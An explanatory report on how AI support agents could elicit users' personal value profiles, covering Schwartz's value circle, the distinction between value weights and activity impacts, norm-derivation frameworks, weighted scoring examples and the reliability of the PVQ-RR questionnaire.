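# How an AI system can learn which personal values matter to its user

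## What are personal values, and why would an AI system need to learn them?

A personal value is something a person finds important across many situations, such as health, security or independence. People largely share the same values and differ in how they rank them. The ranking shows when two values conflict, as when someone must choose between a safe job and an interesting one, or between resting for an evening and keeping a promise to a friend.

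Software now plays a part in such choices. Chatbots give personal advice. Support agents, which are programs that help people act as they wish to, remind users to take their medicine and coach them to eat better. These programs can tailor their help to a user only if they have some representation of what that user finds important. This representation is called a value profile. It consists of the person's value weights, which are how important each value is to them relative to the others. Value elicitation is the process of determining this profile, either by asking the person or by inferring it from what they say and do.

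### Values, goals, preferences and norms

A woman who swims before work, for example, values her health, which matters to her when she eats and sees a doctor as well as when she swims. Her goal is to swim twice a week until the summer. She prefers the early session to the evening one because the pool is quieter. She showers before she gets in because all swimmers are expected to, which makes showering a norm.

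*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values, separates the first three terms in much the same way. Values are the most general. People form goals from their values in a particular context. Preferences are priorities between options, based on those goals and values. Norms come from other people. In its entry on *norms*, the intergovernmental biodiversity platform IPBES defines them as rules about accepted behaviour, which support the values a society holds.

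The review also found that researchers use "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably, but a system that confuses them can make poor suggestions. Suppose a user aims to swim twice a week and prefers the early session, and then the pool closes for repairs. A system that has stored only her preference for the early session can't suggest an alternative. If it has stored that she values health, it can suggest cycling. But if she mainly goes to see a friend who swims at the same hour, cycling alone is a poor substitute. Her goal of swimming twice a week is consistent with either motive, so the system can't tell from the goal alone which value matters to her.

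Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models in *VISTA*. Most methods for personalising these models learn which of two responses a user liked on a particular task, and what they learn doesn't carry over to other tasks. Priorities among values hold across tasks, so a system that learns them need not learn about the user from scratch each time.

### Schwartz's circle of values

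Much of the research on value elicitation takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz derives them from needs that every human group has to meet: individuals' biological needs, coordination with others, and the group's survival and welfare. Since everyone faces these needs, Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognise the same values but differ in how important they consider each one.

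Schwartz's original theory has ten values, but he always held that they blend into one another and that the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides them more finely, into nineteen, partly because of a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that split security into two. Concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not.

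| Higher-order group | Original values | Values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction of thought and of action; stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement; power over people and over resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal and societal security; conformity to rules and to other people's feelings; tradition |
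| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence as caring and as dependability; universalism as concern for justice, for nature and as tolerance |
| On the borders between groups | Hedonism | Hedonism, face (protecting one's public image), humility |

The values form a circle. The closer two values are, the more similar their motives and the more easily one action serves both. Achievement is next to power because seeking personal success tends to raise a person's standing over others. It is across from benevolence because seeking success also tends to get in the way of helping people. More broadly, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

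Schwartz found this structure in samples from 67 nations, and Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values*, recovered the predicted order of all nineteen values across 49 cultural groups. These results strongly support the circle as a description of populations, but it is a weaker guide to one user. The distances around the circle may be unequal, so the values that look most opposed on the diagram need not be the ones that conflict most. The conflict also concerns single acts, and Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue competing values through different acts at different times. Someone can care a great deal about both stimulation and tradition, and spend summers climbing and Sundays at the family table, so a system would be wrong to treat such a profile as a mistake.

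The circle does help a system that has little data. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports that when an outside trait correlates with one value, the correlation usually falls step by step in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for instance, has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism. A good estimate of one value therefore gives some evidence about its neighbours.

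### Why relative importance matters more

Almost any act involves several values at once. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but go against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Knowing that a person finds tradition important is not enough to predict whether they will go, because that depends on how important the values in favor of going are to them compared with the values against it.

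Raw ratings can hide how much a value matters to someone relative to their other values. According to *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, some people rate only a few values highly and others rate most of them highly. Suppose that on a six-point scale Ana gives security 6, self-direction 5 and stimulation 4, while Ben gives them 4, 3 and 2. Ana rates stimulation as highly as Ben rates security, but both put security first and stimulation last, so they would probably choose alike if those two values clashed. A common correction, which Borg and Bardi describe, is to subtract each person's average from their ratings. This gives both Ana and Ben scores of +1, 0 and −1.

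If Ana really does care more about everything than Ben does, the centred scores no longer show it. This loss seems small for an assistant with one user, because it weighs that user's values only against each other.

### Writing a profile down

The simplest form of a value system is a ranking. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) define a person's value system as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, where V is a set of values and R ranks them. R must cover every pair of values, though it allows ties. It must also be transitive, so if health is at least as important as security, and security is at least as important as freedom, then health is at least as important as freedom. They concede that a real person might find two values impossible to compare, which this kind of ranking cannot represent.

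Their worked example uses a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which each participant divided 100 points among six policy options. A matrix of ones and zeros records which values are relevant to which options. The score of a value v is the sum of the points a person gave to the options it is relevant to:

u(v) = Σ VO(v, o) × c(o)

Here c(o) is the number of points for option o, and VO(v, o) is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if not. A participant who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points gets a score of 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination. That order is the ranking. Dividing each score by their total, 340, gives weights that sum to one: roughly 0.29, 0.24, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.09. (Centred ratings like Ana's do not convert this way, because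 some of them are negative.)

The weights carry more information than the ranking, which shows that cost-effectiveness comes above cooperation but not by how much. Adding the weights shows that an option serving both cooperation and nature, with a total of 0.44, beats one serving cost-effectiveness alone.

The matrix is a simple impact model, a record of how options or activities relate to values, and any errors in it also carry over into the profile. In this example, cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every participant, however they spread their points, because the matrix marks it as relevant to all six options, so we can't learn anything about a person from its first place.

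### What a system would do with a profile

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, envision a support agent that keeps an explicit model of the user's goals, the values behind them and the current desires that get in their way, and uses it to decide what to suggest. A chatbot might use a profile of the user's values to decide which considerations to stress, since no single answer can serve every value fully. This need is fairly common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found a tension between values in 25% of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chats.

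It is hard to infer a user's value profile from their past choices, partly because the same choice can have different values behind it. In an example from Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, a person who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

The other obstacle arises with people who want to change their behaviour. Someone who wants to exercise but has skipped the gym for a year leaves a record much like that of someone who does not care about fitness. Chen and colleagues argue that behavioural data covers past and current behaviour, while a support agent's job is to help with behaviour the user wants but does not yet show. In their invented example, a user named John tells his agent that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, but he has not. He wants more variety and asks for swimming. A log of missed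 sessions would not show whether he had lost motivation or wanted more variety.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that direct questions about values often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. They prefer to start from what people do and the reasons they give for it. McKinlay and colleagues likewise report that people struggle to express values outside concrete examples. Schwartz's account suggests that this is because people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions unless the options bring two cherished values into conflict.

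Whether a system should put more trust in a user's behavior or in what the user says depends on the task. What a user did last week is good evidence of what they will do next week. But to help the user do something different, the system needs to hear what they want, because the log of their behavior does not contain it. Chen and colleagues support their proposal with argument and a focus group study. They did not compare the accuracy of profiles from the two sources, so their work does not show how much a profile improves when the user can talk about it.

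### Identification, estimation and aggregation

Liscio and colleagues call the whole task value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification means finding the values relevant in a given context. Estimation means working out how one person ranks them. Aggregation means combining many people's rankings into one for a group. This last step raises political questions, such as whether to stay close to the majority or to protect the person whom the result would suit least. A government drafting an energy policy needs all three steps, but software that serves one user doesn't need aggregation, so this report covers identification and estimation.

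Designers can easily skip identification by using a ready-made list of values, but Liscio and colleagues consider such lists too generic for practical use. In the Dutch energy survey, four annotators instead read the reasons participants had written and agreed on eighteen values, from which the later study kept the five most frequent. A value that is missing from the list can never receive a weight. For example, health is not among Schwartz's nineteen values, so an exercise coach that used only those nineteen could give no weight to the value it mainly serves. Schwartz and colleagues found that the health items in earlier questionnaires clustered with neither kind of security, and they suggested that health is a further value whose meaning may vary considerably between cultures.

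Context also makes values harder to estimate. Liscio and colleagues note that a person might generally put freedom above safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. Schwartz accepts that priorities in a particular situation may vary around a person's general ones, and suggests changing a questionnaire's instructions to measure values at work or in the family. A system can use one profile per user if this variation is small, but needs several if it is large.

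Methods for estimating a profile fall into five broad families, which differ in the evidence they use and the effort they require. Effort affects quality because, as Xu and colleagues point out, people answer long surveys less carefully as they go on.

| Method family | What the system observes | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, such as the PVQ-RR for the nineteen Schwartz values | Ratings or rankings of values, or of short portraits of people who hold them | A fixed set of answers (57 in the PVQ-RR) |
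| Adaptive comparisons | Answers to questions that the system picks one at a time, in light of earlier answers | A small number of choices, sometimes between awkward alternatives |
| Conversation | Values, reasons and corrections in the user's own words | Time, and willingness to talk about oneself |
| Inference from writing | Signs of values in messages, posts or written reasons for a choice | Access to the text, and little or no extra work |
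| Inference from behaviour | Actions and real choices, from which the system works back to priorities that would explain them | Permission to observe, and little or no extra work |

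## How does learning which values matter differ from modelling how activities affect them?

All five families of methods estimate value weights, which might show that health matters more to a user than saving time. But a support agent that knew her weights perfectly still couldn't tell her whether to cycle to work this morning without knowing the impacts of cycling, which are how much it promotes or demotes each of her values in today's conditions. For example, cycling through snow does less for health than cycling on a dry road, and this would be true even if she didn't care about health at all.

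A value bears on a decision only if the person cares about it and the options affect it. *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values* (Kola, Jonker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants an exciting life. This may influence where they go on holiday, but probably not whether they eat pizza or salad tonight. Health is relevant to the choice of meal, because salad promotes it and pizza can work against it.

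*What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) says that nearly all of the literature separates a value's importance from an action's impact on it, though the terms vary. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls the impacts a "grounding" and uses "value system" for the ranking of options produced by applying a person's weights to those impacts. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) defines one function for how important a value is to an agent and another for how the agent assesses a particular fact against that value.

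Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone shares roughly the same grounding, meaning how activities affect values, and that only the weights people give those values vary. Wyner and colleagues let each agent make its own assessment of the effects. In practice, developers would have to build a shared impact model only once, whereas they would have to learn personal impacts from each user.

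### Comparing weights and impacts

| | Value weight | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | About a person's priorities | About what an activity does in a given context |
| Who is best placed to know | The person | Depends on the value: perhaps a doctor for health, but the person for enjoyment |
| Evidence | What the person says about their priorities, and how they choose when values conflict | Measurements, expert knowledge and the person's reports of how things went |
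| Speed of change | Usually slow | As fast as the context changes, so within minutes if it starts to rain |
| Result of a mistake | Advice that favours the wrong value across many activities | Advice that misjudges one activity or context, even if the weights are right |

An agent that confuses what a user values with how activities affect those values will misinterpret her corrections. In *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that advises a user to skip a party because parties usually lead to smoking, which harms health. The user replies that the venue doesn't allow smoking. The agent should now expect this party not to harm her health. If it instead concluded that she cares less about health than it had thought, it would also give her worse advice about food and sleep. The researchers' design keeps the user's values in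 one component and predicts the effects of situations in another, so a correction can change one without changing the other. They leave open how the agent would decide which component to update.

Weights are subjective, and for some values, though not all, so are impacts. Kola, Isufaj and Jonker (2022), in *Does Personalization Help?*, point out that playing cards with friends promotes enjoyment of life for some people and demotes it for others. Someone who loves cards and someone who hates them may give enjoyment the same weight. For a value like this, the user is the best source on both weight and impact, but the system has to ask separately how much enjoyment matters to them and whether they enjoy cards.

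People can also mean different things by the same value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness at work can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the workload. An arrangement can be fair in the first sense but unfair in the second. A system that assumes the wrong meaning will misjudge how activities affect fairness, even if it knows exactly how much the user cares about it.

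Weights can also change quickly. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat context as activating some values and suppressing others. In their example, a person who generally values self-direction may mostly want to relax after an exhausting workday, because the day has activated hedonism. A system could record this as a temporary rise in the weight of hedonism, or as a larger impact of relaxing when the person is tired. Both records give the same prediction for an evening on the sofa but different predictions for other activities, because a higher weight for hedonism also makes a good dinner or a concert more attractive, while a larger impact of relaxing does not.

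Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on records of real behaviour. Adding a component that scores possible actions against the activated values raised the approach's accuracy in predicting people's review ratings from 43% to 47%. This is some evidence for taking context into account, but they did not compare shifting the weights of values with shifting the impacts of activities on those values.

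### From impacts to personal norms

Tielman and colleagues designed their 2018 framework for software that supports people's daily behaviour. In their motivating scenario, a support agent encourages a man with back problems not to carry unnecessary things, such as an umbrella. One day he goes out without it, it rains, and he catches a cold. Leaving the umbrella at home is usually good for his health, but the agent has no way to represent this exception.

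The framework assigns a number to each action's impact on each value, which is negative if the action demotes the value and positive if it promotes it. The number is zero if nobody has entered one. A contextual factor ⟨s, a, v, w⟩ adds w to the impact of action a on value v when the situation has property s. Tielman and colleagues call w a weight, but it doesn't measure how much the user cares about the value. For example, taking an umbrella has a default impact of −1 on health, and the factor ⟨rain, taking umbrella, health, +3⟩ raises this to +2 when it rains.

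Each factor applies to one value only. Snow makes cycling less healthy, for instance, but has no effect on how sustainable it is.

From these numbers the framework derives norms. They are rules for the user's own behaviour and closer to personal preferences than to the social expectations that the word usually refers to. Each one concerns a part of a larger activity, such as taking sunglasses as part of getting ready to drive. The derivation goes as follows:

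1. Any part that the activity can't do without becomes an obligation, whatever its impacts. A driver has to find the car keys.
2. For every optional part, the system adds up the default impacts on all values. A positive sum produces an obligation, a negative sum a prohibition and a sum of zero a permission.
3. The system recalculates the sum for each property of the situation, one at a time. It adds a new norm only if the sign changes.
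4. It does the same for pairs of properties and then for larger combinations, again adding a norm only where the sign differs from that of a simpler case.

If two norms conflict, the one that mentions more of the current situation takes precedence.

Tielman and colleagues apply this to the sunglasses, with safety and punctuality as the values. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the norms the paper derives. Suppose that taking the sunglasses has an impact of +1 on safety and −1 on punctuality, because it takes a moment to find them. The sum is 0, so the driver may take them or leave them. Bright sun raises the impact on safety by 3, so the sum is +3 and the driver should take them. Running late lowers the impact on punctuality by 2, so the sum is −2 and the driver should leave them. If the sun is bright and the driver is late, the sum is 0 + 3 − 2 = +1, so the driver should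 take them. The system needs a separate norm for this case because the norms for sun and lateness contradict each other and neither is more specific.

The sign of the sum doesn't show how much is at stake. As Tielman and colleagues acknowledge, a driver who ignores the norm about keys won't arrive at all, while one who ignores the norm about sunglasses may arrive a minute late. Permissions have a similar problem. An action that affects nothing has a sum of 0, and so does an action with an impact of +5 on family and −5 on health. The framework permits both and provides no further guidance, though the user might want a lot of help with the second.

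Signs are also not enough to choose between alternatives, since two routes to the doctor might both have positive sums. In their follow-up, *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) therefore make the option with the highest sum obligatory and prohibit the others. In their example, route A normally promotes safety by 2 because it has less traffic than route B. Late at night route B is quiet too, and a factor of −5 brings route A's impact down to −3. A route's impact can thus depend on the alternative, so whoever supplies the numbers has to consider the alternatives.

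### Adding the user's weights

Neither version of the framework includes value weights. Tielman and colleagues left them out of the 2018 version to concentrate on context, and suggested a weighted sum as a simple way to add them later. Adding up the raw impacts gives every value the same weight, so two people for whom the umbrella has the same effects would get the same advice even if their priorities differed.

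With weights, the score of an activity a in a context c is

score(a, c) = Σ w(v) × I(a, v, c)

The sum runs over all values v, where w(v) is the user's weight for v and I(a, v, c) is the impact of activity a on v, including any adjustments for context c. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose taking the umbrella also has an impact of −1 on convenience in any weather. Its impact on health remains +2 in the rain and −1 otherwise.

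| Weather | Weights (health, convenience) | Score of taking the umbrella | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1 | Leave it |
| Rain | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.8 | Take it |
| Dry | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1.0 | Leave it |

The advice changes between the first two rows, where only the person differs, and changes back between the last two, where only the weather differs.

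The example also shows roughly how precisely a system needs to know the weights. If health has weight w and convenience has weight 1 − w, the umbrella's score in the rain is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. This is positive whenever w is above one third, so the advice is the same whether health has a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. On a dry day the weights make no difference, because the umbrella is bad for both values. A precise profile is worth the effort mainly when an option is good for one value and bad for another, and the user's weights are close to the point where the advice would change.

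A wrong impact moves the tipping point. Suppose the system records that rain adds only 1.5 to the impact on health, so the umbrella scores +0.5 for health instead of +2. For the user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is now 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the system advises her to leave the umbrella at home. The correct impact gave the same score to the user who cares mostly about convenience, so she gets the advice meant for that user even though the system has her weights exactly right.

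Now suppose she takes the umbrella anyway. The system could explain this by raising the weight of health above two thirds or by raising the impact of the umbrella in rain. Her choice fits both explanations equally well, which is the main difficulty for methods that try to learn weights and impacts together.

### Where the impacts come from

The framework takes its impacts as given, so they have to come from another source, such as experts. In *Linking actions to value categories*, Moonen and Tielman (2020) gave a list of 40 everyday actions to seven researchers and PhD students familiar with work on values. For each action, the participants ranked the three of Schwartz's ten values most likely to lie behind it. A first place earned four points, a second place two and a third place one, so a value could score at most 28 for an action.

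The experts agreed well on some actions, such as protecting one's belongings, for which security scored 24 points. No value clearly stood out for spending time with friends, where hedonism and stimulation tied for the lead with nine points each. The experts linked exercise to achievement (13 points), security (11) and self-direction (9). They couldn't choose health because it isn't on Schwartz's list.

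Moonen and Tielman then turned the scores into a shortlist of likely values for each action and tested it online with 135 people. Participants who chose from the shortlist answered faster and found the task easier than those who chose from Schwartz's full list, and they complained no more often that the answer they wanted was missing. Such a shortlist can help a system decide which values to ask about, but a system can't put it into the formula because it doesn't show whether an action helps or harms a value, or by how much.

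Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask experts to compare options on one value at a time, for example by judging which of two routes is more sustainable. The system uses these comparisons to learn how options affect each value, then learns how much each value matters to a person from the routes that person chooses. The researchers point out that the two tasks can be treated independently. For example, a system could use a questionnaire to find out how options affect each value and still learn from a person's choices how much each value matters to them.

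Experts can't know everything about a user's life, so another option is to ask the user. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) does this for an app that families use to share their locations. Agreements in the app can conflict. For example, a child may have agreed to share her location when she is at the park and not to share it between three and five o'clock, and then go to the park at four. Users rank five values in general: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. They also state how far each agreement promotes each value. When two agreements conflict, the model predicts that the user will prefer the one whose profile of promoted values is closer to their general ranking.

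In a study with 396 people, this information significantly improved predictions of which agreement they preferred. Two simpler facts, which agreement was newer and whether it required or prohibited sharing, could improve them more. The best predictions used all three. The values may have helped less than they could have because the numbers in each profile add up to one, so an agreement's profile shows which values it serves most but not how much good it does overall. An agreement that does a little good in exactly the right proportions would rank above one that does far more good in slightly different proportions.

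Designers can also write impacts down as logical rules. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) describe a robot that has to get to a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and the neighbour's privacy last. Its designers have marked some possible steps with a plus or a minus for one of these values. The robot could take a shortcut through the neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. It could keep to the path but cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety. Or it could use the crosswalk, which promotes safety, and then step into water, which demotes its own condition. Each plus is an argument for a plan and each minus an argument against it, and an argument can't defeat one based on a higher-ranked value. The robot uses the crosswalk and gets wet because the argument from safety outranks every argument against that plan.

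These labels apply to actions, which causes problems when effects build up. Wyner and colleagues point out that one beer can promote happiness but eight lead to a hangover, so they attach impacts to the facts that are true after an action rather than to the action. They also interpret the weight of a value as a minimum standard. Someone who cares little about the taste of coffee will drink even a bad cup, which someone who cares a lot will refuse.

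Rules and ratings are both limited because somebody has to think of each situation in advance. Kola and colleagues aim to predict impacts in situations new to the system. Physical facts are often not enough for this. In their 2020 example, a user named Alice usually enjoys going out with friends, but one evening some people she dislikes join them. The place, time and activity are the same, yet the evening may now demote pleasure. Kola and colleagues therefore describe a situation by eight psychological characteristics, such as how much duty, sociality, positivity and negativity it involves.

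In their 2022 study, Kola and colleagues used these characteristics to predict whether a social situation promotes enjoyment of life, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. The training data came from 150 people, who had described 283 situations from their own lives and rated their effects. The best model was right 72% of the time on situations it had not seen, against 34% for random guesses. But when eight new people judged the same situations, its accuracy for each of them was only 42% to 61%.

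Kola and colleagues conclude that impacts are partly subjective. That seems right, but the drop probably makes them look more subjective than they are. The original participants had lived through the situations, while the eight new people judged strangers' experiences from short descriptions, so some of the disagreement must come from missing information.

The researchers built a personal model for each of the eight people, starting with ten situations from the original data and then asking the person about whichever situation the model was least certain of. The personal models did better than the general model for seven of the eight people, and improved little after about 70 questions. That is a lot for a single value, though a real agent could spread the questions over months. The researchers didn't give their models the written descriptions, because learning from text would have taken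 far more data. Current language models can read such descriptions directly, so this constraint is weaker than it was in 2022. But a model still can't account for Alice's dislike of one of the people at the table unless someone supplies that information.

### Can impacts on different values share one scale?

The weighted sum assumes that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Tielman and colleagues called this assumption "not trivial" in 2018 and listed it with two others in their 2019 follow-up. One is that the numbers measure real amounts, so that +2 is twice as much promotion as +1. The other is that contextual factors are independent and can be added together. This last assumption has obvious exceptions. For example, rain makes an umbrella more useful, but rain with a strong wind can make it useless, so separate adjustments for rain and wind may not add up to the right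 total.

The usual objection to a common scale is that values such as health and friendship have no common unit. The route example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows why this matters. A short route through the city has an impact of −1.8 on efficiency, which reflects travel time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which reflects fuel. A highway route has −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver to whom efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability, the scores are

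city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The highway scores higher because it saves so much fuel, even though it is slower and the driver cares most about efficiency. If we measure time in units half as long, the two efficiency figures double to −3.6 and −4.2. The scores become −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the city route now scores higher even though neither the routes nor the driver has changed.

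So "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. In the formula, a weight is an exchange rate between units of one value and units of another, so the weights have to change when the units do. Halving the weight of efficiency in the second calculation would restore the original result. This answers the mild form of the objection, because two values don't need a natural common unit as long as the person is willing to trade one for the other at some rate.

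It doesn't help if the person has no such rate. Someone may refuse to consider how much money would make up for betraying a friend, or may not know how to compare a career with a family. The formula will still score these options, and the scores will look as precise as the one for the umbrella.

A system can avoid the common scale if it gives up some trade-offs. Luo and colleagues need only a ranking of values, but then even a large gain for a lower-ranked value can never outweigh a small loss to a higher one. A driver who always followed the top-ranked value would take the city route and burn the extra fuel to save a few minutes. Wyner and colleagues compare each outcome only with the person's own standard for the same value, so they never have to weigh taste against health. But an option fails if it falls even slightly short on one value, no matter how well it does on the rest, and they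 acknowledge that this is stricter than real life.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) starts with a grounding that ranks the options for each value without using numbers. People can probably judge which of two routes is greener more easily than they can rate each on a scale. But these rankings identify the best option only if one option is at least as good as the others on every value, as with leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day. When the rankings disagree, the system uses numbers to combine them.

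Differences in units also limit how freely a system can combine weights from one source with impacts from another. In Kola and colleagues' study, the participants who described their own situations rated impacts on a slider from −10 ("fully demote") to 10 ("fully promote"). The slider has the same end points for every value, but fully promoting privacy may not be as large a gain as fully promoting health. Someone who rates how important health is to them in general doesn't have a particular amount of health in mind, so multiplying that answer by a slider rating assumes an exchange rate between values that the person never gave. A choice between two concrete options does contain information about that rate, provided the system has the impacts of both options right.

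## What can a questionnaire tell a system about someone's values?

Ratings of importance are the quickest way to get a whole value profile, though they may not show how much of one value a person would give up for another. Most people can complete a standard questionnaire in under ten minutes, and psychologists have spent decades testing how informative its scores are.

### From abstract words to portraits

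The psychologist Milton Rokeach published an influential early questionnaire, the Rokeach Value Survey, in 1973. It has two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank each list by importance. Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, gives respondents 57 abstract terms with short explanations, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". They choose their most and least important values, then rate the rest against those two on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

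*Methodological Issues in Studying Personal Values* (Roccas, Sagiv and Navon, 2017) points out that people can easily tell the values they care about from those they don't, but may struggle to decide whether to rate equality a 5 or a 6. Schwartz and Cieciuch add that the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less education.

Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaires, which describe other people and ask respondents how similar each person is to them. "It is important to her to have a good time" describes someone who values hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" describes someone who values conformity. The people described match the respondent's gender, and the word "values" never appears. Schwartz assumes that people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

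The direction of the comparison matters too. The portrait describes only what the woman finds important, so a respondent who asks "how much is she like me?" has little else to consider. Someone who asks "how much am I like her?" starts from their own self-image and may think of their age or temperament instead.

### Scoring the PVQ-RR

The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen Schwartz values. The answer options range from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only the two lowest are for portraits unlike the respondent. Schwartz put more options on the upper part of the scale because people find most values desirable and mainly use that part.

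A user's raw score for a value is the average of the three answers. Subtracting the user's overall average, as with Ana and Ben, gives the centred score:

centred score = average of the value's three answers − average of all 57 answers

Suppose Clara and David both average 5.0 on personal security. Clara's average across all 57 items is 4.5, so her centred score is +0.5. David's is 5.5, so his centred score is −0.5. Security is therefore one of Clara's more important values but one of David's less important ones.

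The nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so they can't change independently. If Clara's raw score for personal security drops by one point and her other answers stay the same, her other eighteen centred scores each rise by about 0.05. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study of whether chatbots shift people's values, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) consider this appropriate for measuring priorities. But a system that compares profiles from two dates should also keep the raw scores. Otherwise it can't tell whether a value has become more important to the user or the others have become less important.

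### How reliable are the scores?

Psychologists usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer items meant to measure the same thing. For three items with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly 3r / (1 + 2r), so an alpha of 0.70 means that the items correlate at about 0.44 on average. Six items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.82, because errors in single answers cancel out better when there are more answers.

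Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Alpha averaged 0.70 for the nineteen values and exceeded 0.60 for fifteen of them in at least 41 groups. It was weakest for personal security, at 0.58, and humility, at 0.47. For the four higher-order groups of values, such as conservation and openness to change, it averaged 0.84. The nineteen scores can also be combined into Schwartz's original ten values, which allows a comparison with the older questionnaires:

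| Questionnaire | Items | Usual time | Average alpha for the ten original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 abstract terms | 10–20 minutes | 0.61 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 portraits | 2–5 minutes | 0.57 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 portraits | 4–8 minutes | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 portraits | 4–8 minutes | 0.76 |

The values a questionnaire measures badly depend partly on who answers it. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China. Humility again had an alpha of 0.47, but the alpha was 0.68 for personal security and only 0.55 for benevolence as dependability.

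An alpha of 0.70 is adequate for research that averages over thousands of people, but much less so for a system with one user. Suppose that people's scores for a value have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is plausible for this scale. The typical error in one person's score is then 0.8 × √(1 − 0.70), or about 0.44 points. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the typical error in the difference between them is about 0.62 points. The scores for two values would therefore have to differ by about 1.2 points before a system could be 95% confident that the user's priorities really differ. So a PVQ-RR profile is usually precise enough to separate the top of someone's ranking from the bottom, but not to establish much of the order in the middle. The same uncertainty affects researchers who use PVQ-RR answers to judge what an AI system has inferred from someone's writing.

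A developer can get more reliable scores by measuring values in less detail. Rahman and colleagues split the PVQ-RR into three blocks of 19 items, each with one item per value, and tested them on 100 people. Scores for the four higher-order groups from a single block correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. Those correlations are inflated because each block is part of the full questionnaire, but scores from different blocks still correlated with each other at 0.79 on average. A system that needs only the four broad groups could therefore ask a third of the questions, or fewer if it chose each question based on earlier answers.

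### Do scores last, and do they predict behaviour?

In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, using a questionnaire in which respondents repeatedly choose the most and least important of five values. The correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.55 across twenty values and ranged from 0.42 for face (maintaining one's public image) to 0.75 for concern for animals.

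Scores for broad groups of values tend to be steadier than scores for single values. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, which used portraits, the correlations over time for the four higher-order groups were between 0.71 and 0.78. In one of the German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the correlations for openness to change were between 0.54 and 0.67 over about three and a half years.

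These figures reflect both real change and measurement error. Two measurements with a reliability of 0.70 would correlate at about 0.70 even if nobody's values had changed, so a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with fairly stable values.

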